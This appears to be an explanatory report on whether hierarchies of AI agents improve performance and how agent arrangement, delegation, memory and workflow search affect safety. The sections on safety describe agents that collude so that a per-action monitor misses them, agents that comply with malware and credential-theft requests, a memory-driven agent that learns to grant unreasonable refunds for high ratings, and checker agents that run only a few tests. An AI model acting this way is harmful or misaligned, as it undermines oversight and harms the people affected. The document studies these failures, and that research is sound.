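Better results are the main reason to accept the risks of a hierarchy, but whether a hierarchy improves results depends on the task. In one large comparison, a lead agent with three subagents scored 63.1% on financial research, compared with 34.9% for a single agent. On a planning game, the same arrangement scored 28.2%, while the single agent scored 56.8%.

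### Five arrangements on six benchmarks

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran this comparison with nine models: three sizes of GPT-5, Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5. They kept the task prompts and tools the same and varied the arrangement:

- a single agent
- three independent agents, whose answers are joined together without any comparison
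- a hierarchy, in which a lead agent directs three subagents for up to five rounds
- three peers, who debate for three rounds
- a hybrid, in which a lead agent directs subagents that can also message each other

The six benchmarks brought the total to 260 combinations of model, arrangement and benchmark. The table shows the average scores of the single agent and the hierarchy.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Hierarchy |
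|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent (financial research) | 34.9% | 63.1% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (research questions) | 31.8% | 31.9% |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9% | 62.1% |
| SWE-Bench-Verified (software bugs) | 52.2% | 50.6% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | 27.8% |
| PlanCraft (crafting plans in Minecraft) | 56.8% | 28.2% |

In relative terms, the results for teams ranged from a gain of 80.8%, for the hierarchy on Finance-Agent, to a loss of 70.0%, for independent agents on PlanCraft. Across all teams and benchmarks, the average was a 0.3% loss. Peers scored 34.7% on BrowseComp-Plus and 66.4% on WorkBench, slightly better than the hierarchy on both. Kim and colleagues used only 20 tasks each from SWE-Bench-Verified and Terminal-Bench, so small differences on those benchmarks may be due to chance.

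The records of the runs suggest that the results differ so much because some tasks are easier to divide than others. For a question about a company merger, one subagent can read the news, another can read the company's official filings, and a third can assess the effect on operations. None of them needs the others' findings to start. In PlanCraft, a single agent makes a stone wall by looking up the recipe, moving the stone into place and crafting the wall. The hierarchy gave one subagent the recipe, another the inventory and a third the crafting. The first two jobs were almost unnecessary, and the messages about them used up tokens that the third subagent needed.

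PlanCraft doesn't defeat every team, however, since MANTA beat a single agent on it.

### How errors grow

Kim and colleagues also estimated how far mistakes spread in each arrangement. Relative to a single agent, the factor was 4.4 for the hierarchy, 5.1 for the hybrid, 7.8 for peers and 17.2 for independent agents.

The factor of 17 measures the extra work caused by coordination failures, not the number of wrong answers. The researchers estimated this work from the tokens in each run. Independent agents failed only about 1.2 times as many tasks as the single agent, 63.0% on average compared with 53.4%. The hierarchy failed 53.7%, almost the same as the single agent.

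A lead agent seems to catch some kinds of mistake. Agents working alone left out a fact they had already established in 15.8% to 25.2% of cases, compared with 8.3% in the hierarchy. But the experiment's design partly explains the difference between the hierarchy and the independent agents, because nothing compared the independent agents' answers. A simple vote might have removed some of their errors without a lead agent.

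### When a single agent is already good

According to Kim and colleagues, adding agents stops helping once a single agent solves about 45% of the tasks. They derive this from a regression, a formula fitted to all 260 results. In the formula, the effect of adding agents is proportional to:

0.040 − 0.236 × P

Here *P* is the single agent's score, in standard deviations above or below the average. The effect is zero when *P* is 0.17, a score of about 45%. This threshold is imprecise because the 95% confidence interval for the first number runs from −0.074 to 0.155.

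The 45% threshold is best treated as a rule of thumb. Kim and colleagues call it their most robust finding, but the test they cite instead shows that systems score higher on benchmarks where a single agent also scores higher. The term that produces the threshold, −0.236, is no longer statistically significant once they allow for having only six benchmarks (p = 0.105). Peers also gained a little on WorkBench, where the single agent scored well above 45%, and the hierarchy lost on Terminal-Bench, where the single agent scored well below it.

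Kim and colleagues repeated the BrowseComp-Plus test with three later models. The hierarchy raised the score from 45% to 48% with GPT-5.2, from 36% to 44% with Gemini 3.0 Pro, and from 34% to 48% with Gemini 3.0 Flash. It had made almost no difference on this benchmark with the older models. For each new model, the formula wrongly predicted that the hybrid would be the best arrangement, although it had correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87% of the earlier combinations held back for testing.

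Newer models can therefore benefit more from a hierarchy, at least when searching for information. But better models have since come out, and the retest doesn't show whether the losses on PlanCraft would persist. Better models also raise the single agent's score, so if the rule of thumb holds, teams will be worth their cost only on harder tasks.

### More agents usually means more compute

A team of agents usually uses more tokens than a single agent. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* reports that teams use three to ten times as many for equivalent tasks, because agents duplicate context, exchange messages and summarise their results for each other. When a team scores higher, the reason may be the extra computation rather than how the agents are organised.

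Suppose a single agent solves 50% of a set of tasks and a team of three agents solves 80%. If the single agent made three independent attempts at each task, and a reliable test identified any correct answer, it would solve 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%. The team would do worse than repeated attempts that use a similar amount of computation. Real attempts by one model aren't fully independent, and many tasks have no reliable test, so researchers have to measure how well a single agent does with as much computation as the team.

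Kim and colleagues tried to do this by giving every arrangement the same average budget of 4,800 reasoning tokens per task, but other figures in their paper suggest that the match was incomplete. The single agent could take at most 10 steps, while three subagents with three steps each in each of five rounds could take 45. The single agent also had 3.1 times as many successes per 1,000 tokens as the hierarchy. Since their success rates were almost equal, the hierarchy must have used about three times as many tokens. This makes its losses worse than they look, and part of its gain on Finance-Agent may come from the extra compute.

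### A thousand agents on one proof

Communication also takes a growing share of the budget as a team grows. Kim and colleagues fitted this formula to the number of turns, or rounds of reasoning and response, that a team of *n* agents needs:

turns ≈ 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

It predicts about 157 turns for ten agents, compared with the 7.2 they measured for one. They conclude that once more than three or four agents share a fixed token budget, each has too little left for its own reasoning. For example, four agents sharing 4,800 tokens have 1,200 each.

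The Fermat run had a far larger budget, big enough to leave plenty of room for both coordination and reasoning. Anthropic's first formal proof, published in September 2026, took dozens of agents and a researcher 11 days and about 6 billion output tokens. According to Martin, the lead agent and its 999 helpers finished in 28.7 hours with a third as many tokens (about 2 billion, or 2 million per agent). Their proof was a seventh as long.

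The team had a good deal of help. Anthropic gave it:

- 60 statements to prove, made up of the final theorem and 59 milestones on the way to it
- the definitions those statements use, and a one-sentence sketch of the classical route
- 47 lemmas (smaller results used in a larger proof) that the September run had already proved

The list of statements already split up much of the task, so a lead agent didn't have to. Proofs also suit a large team because a computer can check each one, so agents can build on each other's results without having to trust each other.

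A very large hierarchy succeeded in this run, but the run doesn't show that the hierarchy caused the improvement over September, because the second team also had a newer model, more agents, different tools and the lemmas. Martin's description of the set-up doesn't mention a run with the same help but no lead agent. It does mention runs with 100 agents on one shared machine, more than half of which Anthropic had to stop or restart because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power.

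Other large projects leave the same question open. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes 16 agents that wrote a 100,000-line compiler, a program that translates code into a form computers can run. The compiler cost $20,000 and could build the core of the Linux operating system. At the software company Cursor, a swarm of agents built a web browser that worked as a proof of concept but "fell far short of polished software", according to Wilson Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics*. Finding out whether the arrangement helped would require giving a differently organised team the same budget.

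The best team size is also unclear. In tests on building web applications, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight. But total token use kept rising with team size, and low use per agent doesn't mean the application is good.

### Teams that learn how to organise

In *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together*, Pappu, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) tried more carefully to separate the effect of organisation from that of compute. Three models, o3-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3, worked on problems as a team by discussing them. o3-mini, which did best of the three on the training problems, read transcripts of earlier discussions and proposed strategies for who speaks when, in what role and with what information. One strategy has the agents check each other's calculations step by step before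 they agree on an answer.

The researchers kept the ten strategies that worked best together on 15 training problems and froze them. For each new problem, they ran all ten, and o3-mini chose among the solutions. The table shows average scores on five mathematics and physics benchmarks.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Strongest member alone | 48.8% |
| Three copies of o3-mini using the same strategies | 56.0% |
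| o3-mini playing every role in turn, with about the same compute as the team | 58.7% |
| Team of three different models | 66.7% |

The team's 18-point lead over its strongest member shrinks to about eight points when a single model gets similar compute and the same strategies. The remaining lead seems to depend on using different models, since three copies of o3-mini did slightly worse than one o3-mini working through the roles alone. Many hierarchies use one model throughout, and these results give little reason to expect the same benefit there.

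Different models can correct each other. In one case, o3-mini, DeepSeek and Claude all first got a competition problem wrong. Although o3-mini found the right method, it counted five prime numbers instead of six. DeepSeek corrected the count, Claude checked it, and the team reached the right answer, 3,840.

Pappu and colleagues argue that such cases explain why the team beat a "perfect router", which is counted as solving a problem if any member's own answer is right. The router averaged 59.0%, but it had only three answers to choose from, while the team had ten candidate solutions, so some of the difference may come from extra attempts.

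A second team, made up of different models, did less well on knowledge and logic questions. It averaged 72.8%, while one of its members scored 72.1% when it played every role. At least one of the team's candidate solutions was right on 87.9% of the questions, but the judge agent often chose a wrong one.

Pappu and colleagues suggest that teams gain most where a correct solution is easy to recognise. They showed ten other models pairs of solutions, one right and one wrong, and measured how often the models picked the right one. Across eight benchmarks, this measure had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the team's gain. On most of the benchmarks, however, the models were right close to 50% of the time, as expected from guessing. The gain also tended to be larger where the strongest member did worse, with a rank correlation of about −0.76 in the published scores, so the team may have had more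 room to improve on those benchmarks. The researchers chose older models because stronger ones already solve most of the problems in several of these tests.

Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *The New Science of Managing Agents*, used a much newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol, on 23 hard research problems in mathematics. Independent agents solved 35%, a team of four solved 57%, and an organisation that worked in phases solved 78%. To avoid settling on one line of reasoning too early, the phased organisation explores several, and it has a team check each promising answer.

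These percentages correspond to 8, 13 and 18 problems. The gap between 8 and 18 is unlikely to be chance, but the one between 13 and 18 could be. Exploring more ideas and checking more answers can also take more tokens, so the percentages alone don't show how much the organisation contributed. In another test, Lattimer and colleagues arranged ten agents either as one group or as separate teams. The better structure gained up to 13 points, and which one was better depended on the task.

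There is less evidence that hierarchies improve results by reorganising themselves during use. Pappu and colleagues froze their strategies before testing, so they did not test this. TacoMAS combined restructuring with repeated attempts and a stronger controller model, which makes the effect of restructuring hard to isolate. InfiAgent scored lower on average than plain chain-of-thought prompting, and in another study the best fixed topology did about as well as generated ones. The most direct support is MANTA's ablation, where choosing a starting topology for each task clearly beat using a fixed one. This supports fitting the topology to the task, but it is weaker evidence for changing it partway through or keeping the change for later.

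### The case for fewer agents

Some companies that built hierarchies have since done better without them. Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026) reports that, in comparisons across several business deployments, a single agent with skills (sets of instructions it loads when needed) frequently gave better results than a design with subagents, and was often cheaper and faster. One company used a dozen specialist subagents for customer service, which slowed replies and made it hard to keep a consistent tone. Anthropic observes that companies often give each department its own subagent, so the system copies the organisation chart whether or not the work divides that way.

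Anthropic still recommends subagents in three situations:

- A single agent's performance measurably declines because its context has become too full.
- Several tasks can run in parallel, each in a fresh context that can be thrown away afterwards.
- A single agent struggles to choose the right tool, or its instructions conflict.

The advice about tools appears to contradict Kim and colleagues, who conclude that tasks with many tools suit a single agent. Their regression doesn't support that conclusion well. The relevant term, an arrangement's efficiency multiplied by the number of tools, has a negative coefficient. Single agents are the most efficient arrangement in the study, so by itself the term implies that they do worse relative to other arrangements as the number of tools increases. On WorkBench, the benchmark with the most tools (16), peer agents did slightly better than a single agent.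 The term is also no longer statistically significant when the researchers allow for the small number of benchmarks.

The case against large teams is stronger when the parts of the work depend on each other. In Anthropic's game-building experiment, agents submitted changes to shared code, and each team then had to merge its changes into the main version. As the number of agents rose from 10 to 80, the share of changes that the teams merged fell, steeply with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The 80 Opus 4.6 agents submitted 980 changes in 12 hours but left most of them unmerged, often because the changes conflicted with one another.

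Newer models merged most of their changes, but Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview did so largely because their agents avoided files that other agents were editing. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with real work on shared files. Better models have reduced the conflicts, but the games were still poor, whether or not the agents had a leader.

### Which tasks suit a hierarchy

Hierarchies work best when each subagent can finish its part without information about the others' progress. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* therefore advises developers to divide work by the context it needs, not by type of activity. For example, research on Asian markets and research on European markets can go to separate subagents. But the agent that writes a feature of a program should also write its tests, because its context already contains the reasons for each choice. In one experiment with a planner,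 a programmer, a tester and a reviewer, the subagents used more tokens on coordination than on the work itself.

Whether a hierarchy helps also depends on the size of the task. If the task fits comfortably in one context, a hierarchy adds messages and summaries without solving a problem the single agent had. A large search may exceed what one agent can read, and subagents then help mainly by covering more ground. They don't necessarily finish sooner, since the extra computation can take more time than working in parallel saves. In Anthropic's search for security flaws, the group of 45 agents and the separate agents had only 12 finds in common, so running both covered more than either alone.

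It also helps if the parts of the work are easy to check. A proof checker or a set of software tests lets a lead agent accept good work without redoing it. Anthropic warns that an agent acting as the checker may run only one or two tests and approve the result if they pass, so its instructions should require the full set.

*Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026) notes that, before agents were built on language models, researchers had found that the right organisation for software agents depends on their environment, and had studied when the benefits of a tree-shaped organisation outweigh its drawbacks.

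In the conference example, a lead agent could sensibly send ten subagents to look for venues in ten cities, since each search is separate and the results are easy to compare. One agent is better suited to drawing up the timetable, because moving one talk affects the rooms and times available for the others.

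## Does the arrangement of agents change how safe they are?

Restructuring can only affect safety if the arrangement of agents does, and the simplest way to find out is to compare fixed arrangements. Tests with harmful requests show that arrangement can matter a great deal, but how much depends on the model. These results only partly support the strongest view, which Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026) take in *Position*. They argue that in systems of interacting agents, "safety is determined by interaction topology, not model weights", and that neither larger models nor better alignment (training a model to behave as its developers intend) will solve the problem.

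### The same four roles in 24 orders

Bajaj and colleagues had language models decide on 5,760 loan applications, generated by combining 12 names, five credit scores, four visa statuses, three incomes, four ages and two loan sizes. Four agents, all running the same model, judged each application. A consumer advocate looked after the borrower's welfare, a data scientist assessed the figures, a regulator applied fair-lending rules, and a risk manager watched for losses.

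In the first arrangement, the agents formed a chain. Each read the application and everything the earlier agents had written, and the last one made the decision. The four roles can be ordered in 24 ways, and the share of applications approved varied widely between these orders. In the table, 3B means that the model has three billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

| Model | Orders tested | Lowest approval rate | Highest approval rate | Range |
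|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 24 | 36.4% | 95.4% | 59.0 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 71.5% | 93.2% | 21.7 points |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 8 | 71.5% | 93.0% | 21.5 points |

These figures come from the paper's appendix. The main text also gives smaller ranges, such as 14 points for Llama 70B, without explaining the difference.

In the second arrangement, the four agents worked separately and a judge agent combined their recommendations. With Llama 3B, this system approved 98.3% of all applications, including about 95% of those with low credit scores, so it hardly distinguished good risks from bad ones. With Llama 70B, it approved about 75% of applicants with low scores and 90% of those with high scores.

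The experiments show that arrangement can change a system's decisions, but they don't show that alignment is unimportant, because Bajaj and colleagues never varied it. They correctly point out that the agents were identical in every order, so differences between the agents can't explain the differences between orders. But this doesn't establish whether better-aligned agents would have varied less.

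When Bajaj and colleagues used larger models, the range fell from 59 points to about 22, and the judge no longer approved nearly everyone. Yet they write that sensitivity to order "does not shrink with scale". Their better evidence for a problem with large models is how readily the agents agreed. Agents using the small model agreed about 90% of the time and corrected 20% of errors, while those using the large models agreed over 99.9% of the time and corrected almost none.

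This finding also suggests a simpler explanation for the effect of order. If later agents almost never depart from the first agent's decision, the chain's approval rate is close to the first agent's. The first agent has read only the application, so the range of 22 points would come mainly from the different instructions for each role. With the small model, where agents disagreed more, reordering changed both which agent went first and which made the final decision, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

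Finally, none of the applications was a harmful request. The approval rate depended on the order of the agents, which would worry a lender, but the result doesn't show whether that order affects how likely the system is to help someone commit a crime.

### One misuse test

Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) tested that willingness more directly with ORBIT, a software framework for evaluating the safety of groups of agents. In one test, a user asks agents that control a web browser to do something harmful, such as obtaining other people's login details. The researchers ran 100 such tasks for each combination of model and arrangement.

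A star is a two-level hierarchy in which a lead agent instructs specialists that don't communicate with each other. In a mesh, agents pass work directly to each other. The table shows attack success rates with no added defences, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. These intervals show roughly how far the true rate could be from the measured one.

| Model | Alone | Star | Mesh | Star with shared memory |
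|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0% (0.0–3.7) | 5% (2.2–11.2) | 3% (1.0–8.5) | 0% (0.0–3.7) |
| GPT-5.4 | 3% (1.0–8.5) | 3% (1.0–8.5) | 0% (0.0–3.7) | 4% (1.6–9.8) |
| Qwen3-235B | 17% (10.9–25.5) | 36% (27.3–45.8) | 22% (15.2–31.4) | 34% (25.5–43.7) |
| Llama 70B | 27% (19.3–36.4) | not reported | not reported | not reported |

Moving Qwen from working alone to a star arrangement raised its attack success rate by 19 percentage points, with an interval of 7 to 31. The share of harmful tasks it refused at the planning stage fell from 58% to 14%. It completed about 95% of harmless tasks in both arrangements, so a test of ordinary performance would not have shown the change.

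The rate of successful attacks changed little for the safer models. GPT-5.4 had the same rate alone and in a star. Sonnet 4.6 went from no successful attacks to five, a difference that would arise by chance about 6% of the time. But the test could easily miss a proportional increase in such low rates. The star roughly doubled Qwen's rate, and if it also doubled GPT-5.4's from 3% to 6%, the new rate would still be well within the measured interval.

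Hagag and colleagues call safety training "the strongest predictor of baseline safety", where the baseline is an agent working alone with no defences. This is a reasonable interpretation, but the four models they compared also differ in size, developer and ability, and they didn't vary safety training separately. When the models worked alone, their rates differed by 27 points, more than the 19 points between Qwen's two arrangements. Both figures are uncertain, and the first depends on which models the researchers chose. They don't claim that model choice generally matters more than arrangement.

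The effect of the star also depends on the agents' instructions. When the instructions included a safety warning, Qwen's rate in the star fell from 36% to 7%, which was lower than its rate when it worked alone without the warning.

Another ORBIT experiment better supports the idea that safety is a property of the whole system. In 50 programming tasks, a monitor that judged each action separately reduced a single compromised agent's success rate from 72% to 12%. When two agents colluded, their success rate was 30% with or without the monitor. Each agent's actions could look harmless on their own, but the harm came from their combination.

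### Six models in four arrangements

An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), covered more combinations. It ran six models on the same kind of browser task and added a chain of agents. The table shows the attack success rate for each combination on 100 harmful tasks.

| Model | Alone | Star | Chain | Mesh | Average |
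|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 2% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 1.0% |
| Sonnet 4 | 1% | 1% | 3% | 5% | 2.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 31% | 16% | 7% | 16.0% |
| Qwen3-VL | 9% | 37% | 21% | 20% | 21.8% |
| Llama 70B | 27% | 35% | 26% | 36% | 31.0% |
| Average | 8.2% | 18.2% | 11.0% | 11.3% | |

The rates depend on both the model and the arrangement. The averages differ more between models, from 0.8% to 31.0%, than between arrangements, from 8.2% to 18.2%, but the star arrangement more than tripled the rates for GPT-4o and Qwen3-VL.

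Hagag and colleagues suggest that the star is risky because each specialist sees only a small part of the task. An agent told to click a button can't easily tell what the click is for. In a mesh, each agent sees the whole task and can refuse it. Safety also depends on the details of the hierarchy. With GPT-4o, attacks succeeded 5% of the time against a lead agent with one subagent, half as often as against the model alone. They succeeded 38% of the time against a lead agent with two specialists.

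The riskiest arrangement also depends on the task. In 160 requests for malicious code, attacks on GPT-4o succeeded most often in the chain, at 42.5%, compared with 17.5% in the star and 9.4% for the model alone. GPT-5.4's rate stayed between 0% and 1.2% in all four arrangements. On tasks that involved controlling a desktop computer, even the safer models showed some increases. GPT-5-mini's rate rose from 4.5% alone to 15.9% in a chain, but there were only 44 tasks, so this was an increase from two successful attacks to seven.

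### What else changes with the arrangement

Adding a subagent usually changes more than how the agents are arranged, and it can make them more or less likely to carry out harmful tasks, depending on the model. *Delegated Misalignment* (Ying, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 49 harmful tasks on single agents and then on pairs, in which a parent agent could delegate to a subagent running the same model. The share of tasks fully carried out rose from 30.6% to 77.6% with DeepSeek-V3.2 and from 14.3% to 63.3% with Qwen3-Max. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it fell from 20.4% to 4.1%, mainly because the parent agent refused most tasks and removed the harmful part from most of the others.

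The parent agent's instructions also put it under pressure to perform, for example with a deadline. Without that pressure, DeepSeek's rate in a pair was 46.9%, so the pressure accounted for much of the increase. The remaining increase is uncertain, because Ying and colleagues count a task as carried out if the subagent does everything the parent asked, even if the parent removed the harmful part first. Without the pressure, DeepSeek's parent agent passed on the harmful intent in 28.6% of tasks, slightly less than the 30.6% it had carried out alone.

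Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate such influences in *Operational Reframing and Approval-Framed Delegation in Multi-Agent LLM Safety*. They compared direct requests with a two-agent system in which a planner prepares the work and an executor does it. In five versions of the test, they varied the wording of the request, whether a planner handled it, and whether the executor was told in its instructions that the planner had approved the task.

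With GPT-4o-mini as executor and Claude Haiku 4.5 as planner, the executor complied with 43.3% of 30 harmful requests, run three times each, at both the start and the end of this series. In between, different wording raised compliance by 21 points, and the planner then lowered it by 23, mostly by refusing. In a separate comparison with the same topology, replacing the sentence about approval with an instruction to evaluate the task independently reduced compliance from 60.0% to 13.3%.

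Liu and colleagues conclude that a single measured difference in safety between a lone agent and a multi-agent system doesn't reflect a stable property of the architecture. *SoK* (2026), a review of security in multi-agent systems, similarly notes that the same architecture may raise or lower risk depending on the models, roles or protocols, and asks researchers to state which of these they varied.

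### Changing only the links

Another experiment changed how agents communicate while keeping the agents and topology the same. Agents normally send each other text, but a small trained network can instead convert one model's internal numbers into input for another, which saves tokens. In *Safety of Latent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems*, Huzaifa, Mavali and Eisenhofer (2026) trained such links on harmless mathematics problems, then tested the systems on four collections of harmful requests and scored harmful compliance from 0 to 100.

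Compared with text, the trained links raised the average score:

- from 4.4 to 31.1 in a pair of agents
- from 3.2 to 31.7 in a chain of three
- from 12.5 to 20.8 in a system where two agents report to a third

In the pair, the probability that the receiving agent began its answer with a refusal fell from 0.84 with text to 0.29 with the trained link. One possible reason is that the training rewarded the links for completing tasks but not for preserving refusals.

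The researchers could also repair links without changing the agents. They retrained the links in nine systems where they had deliberately made them unsafe, rewarding refusals of harmful requests and correct answers to harmless ones. The average score fell from 70.3 to 4.8. Accuracy on mathematics was 67.4%, about the same as the 67.2% measured before the links were made unsafe, but accuracy on difficult science questions was 33.6%, down from 36.4%.

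These results show that approving each agent separately isn't enough, since the links between agents can make the system less safe. But the topology didn't change either, so the results don't support the claim that topology determines safety. The figures also may not apply to most of the hierarchies described earlier, because the models tested were small, with one to eight billion parameters, and those hierarchies pass text between agents.

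### A test that could settle the question

The two positions conflict less than their wording suggests. Bajaj and colleagues are right that testing each model alone can't establish that a system is safe, and the ORBIT results for Qwen are a clear example. But the evidence is against their claim that scale and alignment don't decide the outcome, because some models were much safer than others in every arrangement on the browser tasks. On current evidence, safety is best treated as a property of a particular combination of agents, instructions and links.

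A decisive test would vary safety training by itself. Researchers could give three copies of one base model different amounts of safety training and check that all three are equally good at harmless tasks. They would then run each copy alone and in a star, a chain and a mesh, and repeat the test with a larger model from the same family. Three amounts of training, four arrangements and two model sizes make 24 combinations. The researchers would have to keep the wording of requests, the pressure on the agents, any statement about approval and the scoring method the same throughout. In chains, they would also need to vary separately which agent speaks first and which decides last.

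The test would need many tasks because the safest models rarely comply. Reliably detecting a rise in compliance from 3% to 6% would take about 750 tasks per combination, or 18,000 runs in total. If Bajaj and colleagues are right, the three copies would be about equally safe in any given arrangement. If safety training protects a system in every arrangement, more training would shrink the differences between arrangements, even relative to the lower compliance rates. The browser results make the second outcome more likely, but with 100 tasks per combination, they can't rule out that a risky arrangement doubles the compliance rate for a well-trained model too.

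## What happens to safety when a system evolves for performance?

A search for better performance can make a system less safe even when every task in the search is harmless. Shao and colleagues found this when they let AFlow rearrange a programming workflow for 20 rounds. The system refused 36.3% of requests for malicious code before the search and 5.6% afterwards. The new workflow looked innocuous, as it made three attempts at each problem and chose one.

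### The workflow experiment

Both workflows ran on Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from 2024. The original workflow had one step, where the model wrote an answer. AFlow changed the workflow in response to results on HumanEval, which includes no harmful requests. Shao and colleagues kept the version that scored highest.

For the safety test, the researchers gave both workflows the same 160 requests for malware from the RedCode benchmark. GPT-4o graded the answers and counted one as a refusal only if it clearly declined to write the code. As an attempted fix, the researchers also instructed the step that chooses between attempts to pay attention to safety. The counts in the table were calculated from the published percentages.

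| Outcome | Original workflow | After the search | With the safety instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 58 (36.3%) | 9 (5.6%) | 21 (13.1%) |
| Attack succeeded | 87 (54.4%) | 133 (83.1%) | 124 (77.5%) |
| Neither | 15 (9.4%) | 18 (11.3%) | 15 (9.4%) |

After the search, the system refused 49 fewer requests and completed 46 more attacks, while the number of failed attempts hardly changed. The rise in completed attacks therefore seems to come mainly from fewer refusals, and much less from the system completing malware it used to get wrong.

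### Why three attempts refuse less often than one

Suppose each attempt has a 36.3% chance of being a refusal, the three attempts are independent, and the selector takes any attempt that isn't a refusal. The system then refuses only when all three attempts do:

0.363³ ≈ 0.048

That is 4.8%, or about 8 of the 160 requests, close to the 9 the system actually refused. This is only an illustration, because attempts by the same model aren't independent, especially at a low temperature (the setting that controls how random the output is), and the test used 0.1. If the three attempts always agreed, the refusal rate would have stayed at 36.3%, and any tendency to agree would keep it above 4.8%.

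So repetition alone probably doesn't explain the whole fall. AFlow can also rewrite prompts, and a new prompt may have made each attempt less likely to refuse. Testing single attempts from the final workflow would show how much of the fall came from this.

Shao and colleagues also found that the selector tended to choose more detailed answers. In one case, it chose an attempt that contained working code for contacting an attacker's server over one that only printed a message to simulate the contact. This tendency is useful on ordinary programming problems, because a complete program is more likely to pass its tests.

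The selector's rule matters as much as the number of attempts. Under the same assumptions, three rules give very different refusal rates:

| Rule | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| Take any attempt that isn't a refusal | 4.8% |
| Follow the majority | 30.0% |
| Refuse if any attempt refuses | 74.2% |

All three systems have the same agents and links, so a topology diagram wouldn't distinguish them. A search that uses only harmless problems doesn't reward the last rule, because refusing a harmless problem always counts as a wrong answer.

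The safety instruction restored only 12 of the 49 lost refusals. If the attempts had been independent and refused as often as before, the selector would have had at least one refusal to choose from on about 74% of requests, yet the repaired system refused 13.1%. Either the new attempts rarely refused, or the selector still passed over refusals. If the attempts rarely refused, a better selector would help little, and the repair would have to change the attempts.

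### How far the result reaches

With 160 requests, the fall is far too large to be due to chance. But it comes from one model, one search method, one kind of harm and one final workflow, and another search might have found a workflow without a selector. The experiment also doesn't show that automatic search was necessary, since a developer who added three attempts and a selector by hand might have caused the same fall.

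The starting point was also weak, since the original workflow completed more than half of the attacks. For a model that refuses 99% of harmful requests, the same arithmetic gives a refusal rate of 0.99³ ≈ 97.0%, so the share of harmful requests that the system doesn't refuse would triple, from 1% to 3%.

Searching for better performance doesn't always make systems less safe. In *AgentBreeder*, Rosser and Foerster (2025) describe a program that, like ADAS, has a language model write multi-agent systems as code. In one experiment, they searched for capability alone, then measured how often the resulting systems responded safely to harmful questions disguised to get past a model's refusals. They also tested systems that ADAS had found. All the systems ran on GPT-4o-mini. The table compares each system's result with that of the starting design that scored highest on the same benchmark. GPQA is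 a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Benchmark | Safety of the starting design | After AgentBreeder's search | After ADAS's search |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 31.2% | 39.4% | 57.0% |
| MMLU | 17.8% | 58.0% | 76.4% |
| GPQA | 55.6% | 43.8% | 61.0% |

Safety rose in five of the six comparisons and fell in one. Rosser and Foerster conclude that a search that ignores safety has no strong tendency to raise or lower it. Six systems are too few to establish that, but they show that the collapse in the AFlow experiment isn't inevitable. The two studies also used different tests, one with requests for malicious programs and the other with questions. An extra step may weaken refusals in one design and catch harmful answers in another.

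### Gradual and sudden decline

Shao and colleagues also tested changes to the model, the memory and the tools. For self-training, they used Absolute-Zero, a method in which a model sets itself programming tasks and learns from solving them. They measured safety every 10 steps for 200 steps and found a gradual downward trend. They report that such declines can occur even when the training material contains nothing explicitly harmful.

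Memory made one programming agent much less likely to refuse malware requests, even though it had refused almost all of them at first. The agent, based on Qwen3-Coder-480B, worked through 50 software problems three times and stored lessons about how to solve them. With these lessons in its context, its refusal rate on the 160 malware requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and its attack success rate rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references and decide independently raised the refusal rate to 66.9%. This result concerns memory and can't be applied directly to workflows.

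Memory can also cause a sudden loss of safety. In a simulation of customer service, the researchers gave an agent ten test queries after every ten rounds of work. Its behaviour was stable until its safety collapsed at round 60. The logs showed that between rounds 50 and 60 it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it associated refunds with good ratings. The measure is coarse, because each query counts for ten percentage points, but the highly rated refund is a plausible cause of the collapse.

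The tool experiments show a high level of risk, but they do not show safety declining over time. Eight models each received 25 pairs of tasks, in which a tool made for the first task could be dangerous in the second. On average, 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely. When agents were offered outside code with hidden malicious parts, even the most cautious of six models rejected only 7.3% of it. Explicitly instructing that model to check for safety raised its rejection rate to 69.0%.

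Shao and colleagues compared only the first and final workflows, so their results don't show whether refusals fell gradually or mostly in one round. If the three-attempt design caused most of the fall, then most of it happened in the round that introduced that design, and the other rounds may have had little effect.

### Tests on newer models

The closest 2026 studies test stored experience, not workflows. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, had seven models learn from harmless tasks and then gave them harmful ones. The models' weights stayed the same, and only the examples in their contexts changed. Attack success rose in all 21 combinations of model and test. These are four of the results for harmful tasks in a web browser:

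| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 37% | 50% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 53% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 61% |

Claude remained the safest of the seven on this test, but its rate still rose. A longer context doesn't explain the rise. In a version of the experiment where agents kept learning as they worked, GPT-4o's rate reached 51% with stored experience, but only 38% when Zhao and colleagues replaced it with extra instructions of the same length. Retrieving more examples at once also made GPT-4o less safe, even though each example was harmless.

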